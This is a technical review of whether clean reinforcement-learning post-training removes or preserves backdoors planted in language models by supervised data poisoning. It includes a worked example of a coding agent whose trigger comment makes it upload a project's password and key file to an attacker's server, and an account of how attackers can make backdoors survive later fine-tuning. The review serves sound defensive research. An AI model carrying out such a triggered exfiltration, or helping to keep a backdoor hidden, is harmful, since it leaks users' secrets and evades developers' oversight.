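# Whether reinforcement learning erases or preserves behaviors implanted by earlier supervised poisoning

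## Supervised poisoning and the reinforcement learning stages that follow it

Developers train a large language model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, usually takes most of the computing power and teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Then post-training, a series of shorter stages, turns the text predictor into an assistant, a reasoner or a coding agent. It normally starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses. It now normally also includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own responses and an outside signal scores them.

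Each stage starts from the previous stage's parameters, so later stages inherit any hidden behavior that an attacker implants in an early one. Whether the later stages remove it matters in practice because few developers write all their own training data, and some build their products on a model that another company trained.

### Two published pipelines

Most companies say little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the details. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of the institute's 7 and 32 billion parameter models, down to the individual datasets. The institute pretrained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and code. It then did "midtraining" on another 100 billion tokens richer in math, code and instruction following, and briefly trained the model to handle longer documents.

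To get from there to Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it answers, the institute ran three post-training stages:

- SFT on about 2.3 million examples. The prompts came mostly from public collections, and other developers' models, chiefly QwQ-32B, had generated the responses.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) on 200,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Qwen 3 32B supplied the better one and the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B the worse one.
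- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on roughly 100,000 prompts in math, coding, instruction following and chat. An automatic check scores the response: does the answer match the reference, does the program pass its tests? Chat has no such check, so there another language model acts as judge and gives a grade between 0 and 1.

Cursor built its coding agent Composer 2 from an existing model instead of pretraining one from scratch. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the Cursor Research Team, it compared candidate base models on coding knowledge, state tracking and how efficiently they would run, and chose Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor continued the pretraining on mostly code, ended that phase with a short period of SFT on coding tasks, and then applied large-scale RL. During RL, the agent receives a software task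 and an isolated copy of the codebase, makes several attempts, and earns rewards for correct and concise code, with extra rewards and penalties for such things as communication style and unfinished to-do items. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* counts only two phases, continued pretraining and RL, so a reader could miss the SFT step. Cursor used the same recipe and the same Kimi base for Composer 2.5, according to the deeplearning.ai article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

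Post-training commonly starts with SFT and ends with RL, but not always. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces how the recipes changed. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used SFT on about 10,000 examples, then a reward model trained on human preferences, then RL against that reward model. DeepSeek R1 went through a small SFT stage, a long RL stage, a second SFT stage on some 800,000 responses sampled from the RL model, and another round of RL. Several laboratories now finish with on-policy distillation, which trains one model to match a number of specialist models. A finding about SFT followed by RL may therefore not carry over to a pipeline that returns to SFT afterwards.

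### What each kind of training changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of an example response more probable given the tokens before it. It doesn't score the response, and it works the same way whether or not the model would ever have produced that response unprompted. SFT is therefore as good at implanting unwanted behavior as it is at teaching a format or a new skill.

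DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The pairs are fixed beforehand, so training doesn't sample from the model. The model learns more from the contrast between the two responses than from the quality of either. Ettinger and colleagues demonstrated this with a development model. Further SFT on only the Qwen 3 32B responses lowered its average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same kind of responses, paired with weak ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, raised it to 72.9.

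PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are both policy-gradient algorithms. "Policy" here just means the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The loop goes like this: sample some responses from the model, score them, then make the tokens of the better-than-expected responses more probable and the tokens of the worse-than-expected ones less probable. Because the training material is what the model itself has just sampled, researchers call such training on-policy. (Large systems generate and train at the same time, so the samples lag a little behind the current parameters. Both the Olmo and the Cursor teams went to some trouble to keep that lag small.)

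PPO and GRPO differ in how they calculate the expected reward. PPO also trains a value function, which estimates at each token how much reward the response will earn. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on an agent that writes research reports, argues for keeping the value function because without it, training has more trouble distinguishing a response that scored well by accident from one that scored well on merit, especially over long tasks. GRPO drops the value function and compares responses with each other. Suppose the model answers one math problem eight times and gets it right three times, earning 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The group average is 0.375, so training pushes each correct answer up by 0.625 and each wrong one down by 0.375. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, there is no push, and Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups.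 Cursor's algorithm for Composer 2 is a variant of the same idea.

Developers choose the reward separately from the algorithm. It can come from a reward model, which is a language model fine-tuned on human (or machine) judgments of which of two responses is better, or from an automatic check, as in RLVR. Most of the experiments on implanted behaviors pair PPO with a reward model and GRPO with checks. The term "preference training" covers both PPO with a learned reward model and DPO, because both teach from preferences. Developers often add a KL penalty to the objective, which penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that the RL stage started from. Cursor kept this penalty, and the Olmo team left it out.

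### Poison, triggers and backdoors

Poison is training data that an attacker inserts to implant a behavior. Some implanted behaviors appear regardless of the input, while a backdoor behavior appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a coding agent whose backdoor is triggered by a short code comment that looks like a leftover test marker. When the agent comes across this comment in a software project, it issues a command that sends the project's file of passwords and keys to a server the attacker controls. The researchers implant the backdoor with ordinary supervised training on matched pairs. Each pair shows the same stretch of work twice, once with the comment, followed by the malicious command, and once without it, followed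 by the normal next step. The examples without the comment make the backdoor hard to notice because they teach the agent to behave normally on normal code.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the implanted behavior. If the agent produces the upload command in 30 of 100 code contexts that contain the comment, the ASR is 30%. Zhan and colleagues also run the same 100 contexts without the comment and call the result the false triggering rate. This rate should be close to zero, because a high rate would mean the behavior is a general defect that depends little on the trigger. The ASR can change with where in the interaction the trigger sits, so two figures are comparable only if the triggers were inserted in the same way.

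One way for an attacker to implant such a behavior in somebody else's model is through the SFT data. Olmo 3's SFT data come from more than a dozen prompt collections made by different groups, with responses from models that still other groups built. Ettinger and colleagues filter this material heavily, removing examples with unclear licenses, unfinished reasoning, wrong answers, failed tests, heavy repetition or mentions of other developers. These checks would presumably remove some poisoned examples, but they target poor quality and may miss an example that is good apart from its response to a rare marker.

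The other way in is a ready-made model. Here the attacker implants the backdoor first and releases the model, and an unsuspecting developer adapts it. In the scenario that Zhan and colleagues study, the attacker knows roughly what the developer will use the model for and which agent software will surround it, but never sees the developer's training data. The developer keeps full control of the SFT and RL that come afterwards. They point to Composer 2 as an example of a product built in this way. (This is a remark about access. Neither the Olmo paper nor Cursor's report gives any reason to suspect that something is wrong with the data or with Kimi K2.5.)

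The route matters for any experiment because it determines what training the poison goes through before RL. If the poison is in the SFT data, preference training or RL comes next. If it is in a model that the developer downloaded, the developer's own clean SFT usually comes first and may weaken the backdoor before RL starts. Poison in the pretraining corpus, which is largely text from the open web, goes through even more training before RL. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can also poison the RL data itself, but that is a different question from what clean RL does to an existing behavior.

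### Erased, suppressed or preserved

When a model with an implanted behavior goes through RL on data and rewards that no attacker has touched, the behavior may be preserved, suppressed or erased. It is *preserved* if the model still shows it, *suppressed* if the model no longer shows it but a little further training brings it back, and *erased* if it is gone and a little further training does not bring it back. An ordinary test can't distinguish suppression from erasure, because the trigger has no visible effect in either case. The difference matters because a customer who fine-tunes a model with a suppressed backdoor might revive it without knowing it was there.

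Many poisoning experiments measure attack success rate only once, right after supervised fine-tuning. This shows that the attack worked on the fine-tuned model, but the deployed model may behave differently because it may first go through DPO and a long RL run.

Measuring ASR only at the end of the pipeline shows whether the finished model misbehaves, which is what users care about most, but it does not isolate the effect of RL. If the final ASR is 5%, the poison may never have taken hold, so that ASR was already 5% after SFT. The attacker's model may instead have started at 100%, with the developer's clean SFT reducing ASR to 5% and RL having no effect. Or ASR may have been 90% when RL began, and RL lowered it to 5%. A high final ASR is somewhat more informative because it shows that the behavior survived every stage, but RL might still have lowered ASR, raised it or left it unchanged.

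Researchers can solve this by running the same test at each boundary between stages. Zhan and colleagues did this with a chain of four models (clean, backdoored, after SFT, after RL), and they report the attack success rate after SFT and again after RL. The Olmo release also helps because it includes intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so other researchers can poison a copy at one stage and follow it through the rest.

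Small changes in ASR across an RL stage may be sampling noise. With 100 test inputs and a true rate of 20%, the standard error of a measured ASR is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points. A change from 20% to 22% is therefore no evidence that RL had an effect, and a change from 20% to 12% is suggestive at best.

Even a careful comparison of a model before and after RL shows only whether the behavior still appears, not whether a missing behavior was erased or merely suppressed. To distinguish the two, researchers can briefly train the model further and test the trigger again. They also need to give the same training to a control model that was never poisoned, because that training could itself teach the behavior. If both models learn the behavior at the same speed, RL had probably erased the backdoor. If the previously poisoned model learns it much faster, some of the backdoor was still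 in its parameters.

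## What the training objective does to a behavior it never scores

Clean reinforcement learning can change an implanted behavior directly or indirectly. The direct effect requires the model to show the behavior during training and lose reward for it. The indirect effect occurs when training on unrelated prompts changes weights that the behavior also depends on. The direct effect is simple enough to work out by hand, at least for a model reduced to a single choice.

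### The push on one bad response

Suppose that a model has only two possible responses to some prompt, a good one and a bad one, and that an attacker implanted the bad one. The model assigns each response a raw score, called a logit, and converts the two logits into probabilities:

π(bad) = exp(z_bad) / (exp(z_bad) + exp(z_good))

π(good) = 1 − π(bad)

A real model assigns logits to tokens and builds its response one token at a time, but the arithmetic carries over to the token at which the two responses diverge. Let f be the share of training prompts that are this prompt, and let r_bad and r_good be the rewards. The prompt then contributes this much to the expected reward:

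J = f · (π(bad) · r_bad + π(good) · r_good)

Raising z_bad a little moves probability from the good response to the bad one, at a rate of π(bad) · π(good). Each bit of probability that moves exchanges r_good for r_bad. The gradient on the bad response's logit is therefore

∂J/∂z_bad = f · π(bad) · π(good) · (r_bad − r_good)

Training moves the logit in the direction of the gradient, so a bad response that earns less than the good one loses probability. Lambert derives the general version, in which the gradient is an average over sampled responses of the reward times the gradient of the response's log-probability. PPO and GRPO estimate that average from the responses they sample, so an unsampled response adds nothing to the estimate.

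Any one factor in the formula can eliminate the direct effect of training on the behavior. For backdoors, the obvious factor is the frequency f, because attackers choose triggers that ordinary data rarely contains. If no training prompt contains the trigger, f is zero and so is the gradient, however severely the reward would punish the behavior.

The reward gap matters just as much, because if both responses earn the same reward, the gradient is zero on average. Individual samples may still push the logit up or down, but these pushes average out. Nearly all of these algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward, which makes the individual pushes smaller without changing their average.

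The product π(bad) · π(good) peaks at 0.25, when the model is equally likely to give either response, and shrinks towards zero as one response becomes nearly certain. With f = 1 and a reward gap of 1, a response that the model gives 99% of the time gets a gradient of size 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. So a firmly implanted behavior gets about one twenty-fifth of the gradient it would get if the model produced it half the time.

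Supervised training doesn't have this weakness. Its loss on the good response is −log π(good), and the gradient toward the good response's logit has size 1 − π(good), which is 0.99 in the same situation. The more firmly the model holds to the bad response, the harder a supervised example pushes against it. (The example has to exist, of course. A clean SFT set without the trigger has f = 0 as well.)

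| π(bad) | Policy gradient, reward gap of 1 | Supervised gradient toward the good response | Chance that 8 samples include a good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 99.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 7.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.999 | 0.8% |

In the two-response model with a step size of 0.1, the average policy gradient takes about 540 updates to reduce the probability of the bad response from 99% to 50%, while supervised training takes about 28. Starting from 99.9%, the figures are roughly 5,000 and 40. In this model, the number of updates grows with the odds in favor of the bad response under the policy gradient, but only with the logarithm of those odds under supervised training. Real optimizers rescale gradients, so these counts don't predict the length of any real run.

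### The exploration problem

The last column of the table shows the same weakness in terms of sampling. GRPO can reinforce the good response only if at least one sample in the group is good. When the model gives the good response 1% of the time, a group of eight contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. The other 92.3% of groups consist of eight bad responses with equal rewards, so they produce no update.

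When a good response does appear among mostly bad ones, GRPO reinforces it strongly. As described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by DeepSeek-AI, the algorithm divides the difference between each response's reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation. If one response in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 instead of 0.875. Lambert notes that this division favors questions on which nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong, and that some variants of the algorithm omit it. GRPO therefore corrects an entrenched bad response rarely, but on average about three times as strongly as it would without the division.

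PPO spreads the correction differently across samples. Suppose its value function has learned from clean prompts to predict a reward of 0.9 on this sort of task. Every bad response then scores 0.9 below the prediction, and training pushes its probability down even if the model never samples a good one. But each push is tiny, because changing the logit of a response with 99% probability barely changes its log-probability. In this example the bad samples supply nine tenths of the total push and the rare good samples one tenth, and the total is still 0.0099. A better baseline makes learning steadier, but it can't make an entrenched response easier to remove on average.

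Clipping can further slow the replacement of a bad response. Both algorithms limit how much a batch of samples can change a token's probability relative to the model that generated them, and a token that passes the limit gets no further push from that batch. Lambert points out that this can hold back rare but important tokens, the ones that would replace a bad response. DeepSeek-AI set an unusually loose limit and warns that tighter limits cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance.

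The sampling temperature also affects how often the good response appears. Temperature divides the logits before sampling, so a value below 1 makes likely responses even more likely. DeepSeek-AI sampled at temperature 1 in the first RL stage of R1 and at 0.7 in the second, where higher values led to incoherent text. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 changes odds of 99 to 1 against the good response to about 710 to 1, and reduces the chance that 16 samples include it from 14.9% to 2.2%.

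DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, a version of the model that skipped SFT, for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question, which makes about 333,000 groups of responses. Suppose a trigger had occurred in one training question out of 10,000 and the model had misbehaved on it 99% of the time. About 33 groups would have contained the trigger, and about five of those would have contained a response without the misbehavior that training could reinforce. Five groups might start a change, particularly with the amplified advantages, but they are weak grounds for concluding that a run of 5 million responses removed the behavior.

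### One score for the whole response

So far, the bad response has been a complete response with its own reward, but an implanted behavior is often only part of a response. For example, the coding agent from the first section may upload a password file and then fix the bug correctly. If the reward depends only on whether the bug is gone, the upload is rewarded along with the fix.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. With three successes in eight attempts, as in the earlier math example, each token in a success gets +0.625 and each token in a failure gets −0.375. If the upload command occurs in two successes and one failure, its advantages sum to 2 × 0.625 − 0.375 = +0.875, and training makes the upload more likely. If it occurs in one success and two failures, the sum is −0.125, and training makes the upload slightly less likely.

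The earlier formula also gives the average effect if average rewards replace the two fixed ones. If the agent includes the action with probability q, the average push on it is proportional to q · (1 − q) · (average reward with the action − average reward without it). An upload that doesn't affect the fix gets no push on average, only noise. If the upload uses up a turn the agent needed, training weakens it slightly. If it tends to accompany success, for whatever reason, training strengthens it.

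*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) shows how strong this last effect can be. In its experiment, three honest participants and one attacker generated responses for RL and trained on the shared pool. The attacker submitted correct solutions to grade-school math problems with an irrelevant phrase added at the start of the reasoning. The reward checked the format and the final answer, neither of which the phrase affected. But the attacker's responses were always right, while the honest participants' 1.5 billion parameter models often got the answer wrong. Within about 40 iterations, nearly all of the honest models' own responses contained the phrase.

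This is an attack on the RL stage itself, so it doesn't show how often clean training strengthens an existing backdoor. In clean RL, nobody arranges for the unwanted part to accompany success. The attack does show that RL can teach a behavior that the reward never scores. Blagoev and colleagues also tested the remedy that the formula suggests. They used a second language model to check each response and removed the reward from any it classified as malicious, and the models no longer learned the phrase. Another attack taught the models that 2 and 2 make 5, but they unlearned this after about 50 iterations.

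PPO can in principle separate the upload from the fix, because it gives a token credit only for the change in the value function's estimate. If the chance of fixing the bug is the same before and after the upload, the upload should get roughly no credit. How well this works depends on the value function's accuracy, and language-model developers have often dropped the value function because it is hard to train. PPO still wouldn't remove the upload in this case, because it doesn't push the probability of an action with no credit up or down.

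DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward covered only correct answers and correct format, and after a long RL run the model still sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. R1's helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while its safety reward model scored the reasoning as well. An implanted habit confined to the reasoning could therefore go unscored for helpfulness but still lose reward for safety.

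Training can change how often an implanted action appears even when the reward ignores it. Suppose a model has three possible responses: a correct one with the implanted action (60%), a correct one without it (20%) and a wrong one (20%). Correct responses earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, so the average reward is 0.8. The gradient on each response's logit is its probability times its reward minus the average, which gives +0.12, +0.04 and −0.16. Both correct responses become more likely, but the more common one gains faster. By the time the wrong response has fallen to 1%, the response with the implanted action has risen to about 90%, making it about 10 times as likely as the correct response without it, up from 3 times at the start.

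This happens only where the model chooses among all three at one point. If it chooses the action and the answer at separate, unconnected tokens, the average push on the action is again zero. A real model lies somewhere between the two cases. Zhan and colleagues saw small increases in attack success during some of their GRPO runs but did not establish the cause, so this mechanism is only a possible explanation.

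### The KL penalty and where it leads

A KL penalty changes the picture because it makes the starting model part of the objective. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write the PPO objective in its usual form, with the SFT model as the reference:

maximize E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over responses y sampled from the model, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over those responses. A larger coefficient β penalizes moving away from the reference more heavily.

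For a single prompt, this objective has an exact solution. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so the marginal value of probability has to be the same for every response. That value is r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert reaches the same result by rewriting the objective as a single KL divergence.

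Dividing the solution for one response by the solution for another removes Z:

π_opt(bad) / π_opt(good) = (π_ref(bad) / π_ref(good)) · exp((r_bad − r_good) / β)

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds are the same as in the reference model. When the SFT data contained the poison, the reference model does too, so the penalty preserves it. If the odds drift in either direction during training, the penalty pulls them back to where they started.

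When the rewards differ, even a small gap can outweigh the penalty if β is low. If the reference model gives the bad response 90% of the time, the odds of that response are 9. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the new odds are 9 · exp(−10), or about 0.0004. A gap of only 0.22 would make the two responses equally likely. With β = 1, a gap of 1 leaves the odds at 3.3, and the model still gives the bad response 77% of the time. The effect depends on the reward gap relative to β, so coefficients from different recipes are comparable only if their rewards are on the same scale. GRPO complicates this further because it divides rewards by their standard deviation, which rescales them by a different factor in each group.

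Blagoev and colleagues considered the penalty as a defense against their attack, since it keeps a model near its original state, but found it insufficient. This is unsurprising given the formula, because a phrase that reliably accompanies higher reward can raise the reward by more than a modest penalty takes away.

The solution describes the end point of training, but a run may stop long before it gets close. If the odds of the bad response start at 99 and the gap is 1, the bad response is almost gone at the optimum for β = 0.1. But at the start of training, 92% of GRPO groups of eight samples contain no good response.

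Training computes the penalty, like the reward, only on the prompts it samples. If a triggered prompt never occurs in training, the objective contains no reward or penalty for it, so the model's response to that prompt does not affect the objective. If the model stored its behavior for each prompt separately, clean RL would leave the backdoor unchanged.

### Spillover through shared parameters

Language models don't store behavior that way. The same parameters produce the response to a code file with the trigger comment and to one without it, so an update from the second changes the first. Zhan and colleagues give an approximation for the size and direction of this effect. Define the poison's loss as L_bd = −log π(bad response | triggered prompt), which is low when the backdoor is strong. Let G_bd be the gradient of this loss with respect to the parameters, and let g be the gradient of the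 clean training loss. A training step with learning rate η replaces the parameters θ by θ − η · g. To first order, the poison's loss then changes by

ΔL_bd ≈ −η · G_bd · g

where G_bd · g is the inner product of the two gradients. If it is positive, the clean step also lowers the poison's loss, and the backdoor gets stronger. If it is negative, the backdoor gets weaker. If the two gradients are at right angles, the step has no first-order effect.

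Clean training might weaken the backdoor if an agent that learns to continue with the normal next command also does so in files with the trigger. It might also strengthen the backdoor by making the agent better at writing valid commands, including the malicious one.

Each step has a tiny effect, so the total depends on whether the steps change the probability of the bad response in the same direction. If the inner product is 2 and the learning rate is 0.001, one step lowers the poison's loss by 0.002 and raises that probability by 0.2% of its current value. A thousand steps in that direction would multiply it by about 7.4, for example from 5% to 37%. A thousand steps in the opposite direction would reduce it from 5% to 0.7%. If the direction of each step were random, a thousand steps would typically change the probability by only about 6% of its starting value.

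Zhan and colleagues measured the sign for clean supervised gradients on three backdoored models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They divided the inner product by the length of G_bd and got −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135, which predicts that clean SFT will erode the backdoor. It did, in all three. They then took the attacker's part and adjusted the models before release so that the values turned slightly positive, between +0.001 and +0.024. The backdoors survived SFT much better, though in the 7 billion parameter model SFT still eroded them somewhat despite the positive sign. The approximation holds for the next small step, and the gradients change as training goes on. (The adjustment also made the backdoors stronger to begin with, so the change of sign can't take all the credit.)

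They say that their analysis doesn't predict the effects of RL. The formula applies to any small gradient step, whatever the loss, but they compared the poison's gradient with supervised gradients and not with GRPO's, which could differ a good deal. GRPO's gradient comes only from responses the model already gives, weights some of them positively and others negatively, and vanishes for any group in which all rewards are equal. As a model masters its training tasks, more groups are uniformly correct and contribute nothing. This is a reason to expect less spillover per response from RL than from SFT, though it doesn't tell us the direction of the remaining spillover. The forgetting measurements in the next section are relevant to this expectation.

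The KL penalty keeps responses to clean prompts close to the reference model's, which indirectly limits some of the parameter changes that could disturb the response to a triggered prompt. It can't limit changes that don't affect the clean responses.

### Penalties and run lengths in published recipes

Several published recipes use a weak penalty or none, so the reassuring closed-form result describes them poorly. Lambert observes that penalties became less common as developers moved from preference rewards to verifiable ones, and that many reasoning projects dropped them entirely. *Kevin* (2025), on a model that writes code for graphics processors, gives one reason for leaving the penalty out. When training became unstable and the outputs became nonsensical and repetitive, the developers tried a penalty with β = 0.001. The reward stopped improving, while it kept rising in the run without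 the penalty, so they limited the size of the gradient instead.

The Allen Institute for AI also dropped the KL penalty between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives coefficients between 0.03 and 0.1 for the RLVR stages of the different model sizes, the largest of which used GRPO with 16 samples per prompt. Cursor kept a penalty, but the *Composer 2 Technical Report* warns that the variance of a KL estimate can become extremely large once the divergence is large, so a penalty may be least reliable when a model has moved far from its reference.

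DeepSeek-AI used β = 0.001 for R1-Zero and R1. It also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, or about 25 times over R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. A reference that moves with the model only slows its departure from the starting point. If training reached the optimum between replacements, each round would multiply the odds by exp((r_bad − r_good) / β) again, so even a small reward gap would compound. Responses with equal rewards would keep their odds, but any drift present at a replacement would become part of the new reference, and the penalty would then preserve the drifted odds.

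With no penalty, the objective doesn't favor the old odds between equally rewarded responses, so any split between them is optimal. The final split depends on where the model started, on sampling noise and on the kind of advantage that the more common response had in the three-response example. This makes it harder to predict what happens to a behavior that is never scored. If a developer does sample the bad behavior and give it a lower reward, however, training will remove it more easily, because no penalty counteracts the reward gap.

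Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty need not move a model far from its reference. The *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a GRPO run on a model for mostly perceptual tasks, with the penalty disabled, eight responses per prompt and 150 steps. The KL divergence from the reference stayed below 0.3 throughout. If that figure refers to whole responses, a response that the reference gave 90% of the time on a typical prompt could not have dropped below about 61%. But the figure is an average over the training prompts. A change in the model's response to a trigger present in one prompt out of 10,000 would hardly affect it, and a change in its response to a trigger absent from training would not affect it at all.

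The length of the run matters at least as much. Zhan and colleagues also trained for 150 GRPO steps, against R1-Zero's 10,400. Steps differ in size, so the number of responses is a fairer measure. By that count, R1-Zero's run (5.3 million) was about 11 times as long as Leum-VL's (468,000). A longer run gives the model more chances to produce a good response to a triggered prompt. It also lets small spillovers accumulate in either direction, and the first-order formula becomes less reliable as the model moves away from the point where the gradients were measured. A backdoor that is unchanged after 150 steps may therefore not survive 10,000, and one that weakens slightly may later recover.

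Long runs also train mostly on narrow rewards. R1's second RL stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek-AI applied preference rewards only in the last 400. These included the safety reward, which covers the whole response and is the most likely to penalize an implanted misbehavior. DeepSeek-AI kept this phase short because longer training against a reward model may lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to score well without getting better.

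## Forgetting after reinforcement learning and after supervised fine-tuning

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at tasks it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A backdoor is also learned in an earlier stage, so clean training on other tasks could erode it too. Measurements of how much SFT and RL damage a model's ordinary abilities are therefore indirect evidence of whether a backdoor would survive each method. They also test the previous section's expectation that RL disturbs behavior on unrelated prompts less than SFT does.

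### Old abilities at equal new-task performance

A run that learns little of the new task will also forget little, so a fair comparison of forgetting must hold new-task performance equal. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did this by training dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, then keeping only the runs from each method with the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on old ones.

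The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on math questions, chemistry questions or tool use, with the same prompts for SFT and RL. DeepSeek R1 wrote the example answers for math and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. The researchers measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and coding.

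As new-task accuracy rose, the RL models' scores on the old benchmarks stayed almost flat, while the SFT models' scores fell. The fall was steepest in math, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop on the old benchmarks. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT models' old-benchmark scores fell little at first, then a lot as the models approached high accuracy on the new task.

One of their measurements is especially relevant to backdoors because it used text unrelated to any of the training tasks. They gave the models random Wikipedia paragraphs and checked whether each model still represented the same paragraphs as similar to each other. An RL model scored 0.94, where 1 means no change from the starting model, and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

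### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. The best one they found was the KL divergence between the starting model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

E_x [ KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x)) ]

KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the starting model and π is the fine-tuned model, takes the two models in the opposite order from the KL penalty. It averages over the starting model's responses, so it is large when the fine-tuned model has nearly stopped giving a response that the starting model often gave. For example, if the starting model gives two answers half the time each and the fine-tuned model gives them 99% and 1% of the time, KL(π₀ ‖ π) is 1.61 but KL(π ‖ π₀) is only 0.64.

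They tested the relation most thoroughly on a toy problem, in which a small neural network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. They then trained the network on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Across about 500 runs per method, a single curve for both SFT and RL, relating forgetting to KL divergence, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The size of the parameter changes accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, the KL curve fitted less well, with an R² of 0.71.

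The toy problem also made it possible to calculate, for every picture, the distribution over correct labels closest to the starting network's. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution forgot even less than RL. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with RL gave the same trade-off as RL itself. The paper concludes that forgetting depends on the distribution the model learns and not on the algorithm. RL does well because it reweights responses the model already gives, while SFT moves the model towards whatever distribution the example answers come from.

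To find out which feature of RL was responsible, they compared four methods on the chemistry task. A model rewarded for its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, forgot about as little as a model trained with GRPO. A model that learned from correct and incorrect answers written by other models forgot about as much as one trained with SFT. RL's advantage therefore came from on-policy sampling, and penalizing wrong answers contributed little.

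They back this up with a theorem. If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the closest always-correct distribution drops the wrong responses and scales up the correct ones in proportion:

q(y) = π₀(y) / π₀(all correct responses), for correct y

Under suitable conditions, policy-gradient training converges to this distribution, which would fully preserve an implanted action inside a correct response. In the previous section's three-response example, the closest always-correct distribution assigns 75% probability to the correct response with the implanted action and 25% to the correct response without it, so the odds stay at 3 to 1.

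But plain gradient steps took those odds to about 10 to 1. The proof assumes that each update fits the reweighted distribution exactly, or with errors that shrink to zero, and a plain gradient step does neither. The KL divergence from the starting model, KL(π ‖ π₀), is only slightly larger for the drifted distribution (0.26) than for the closest one (0.22). A small KL divergence is therefore compatible with a large change in how often one particular action appears.

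### Forward KL, reverse KL and on-policy data

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared SFT and RL on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three target tasks: instruction following, general knowledge (the MMLU benchmark) or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. They then measured the gain on that task and the average drop on the others, on a math benchmark and on two safety datasets. The SFT answers came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, filtered for correctness, and RL meant GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05. For the larger models, in percentage points:

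| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
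| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The gains are unequal, so some rows are less informative than others. In the instruction-following rows, SFT produced larger gains than GRPO, which may explain part of its extra forgetting. In the Countdown rows, GRPO produced much larger gains than SFT and still caused no measurable forgetting.

Chen and colleagues explain the gap using the KL divergence between the model and its training target, π*, instead of between the model and its starting point. SFT minimizes the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), which averages over the target's responses, so the model has to put some probability on every response the target gives. RL with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the penalty's optimum from the previous section. The reverse KL averages over the model's own responses, so it penalizes responses the target rarely gives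 but allows the model to leave out some that the target does give.

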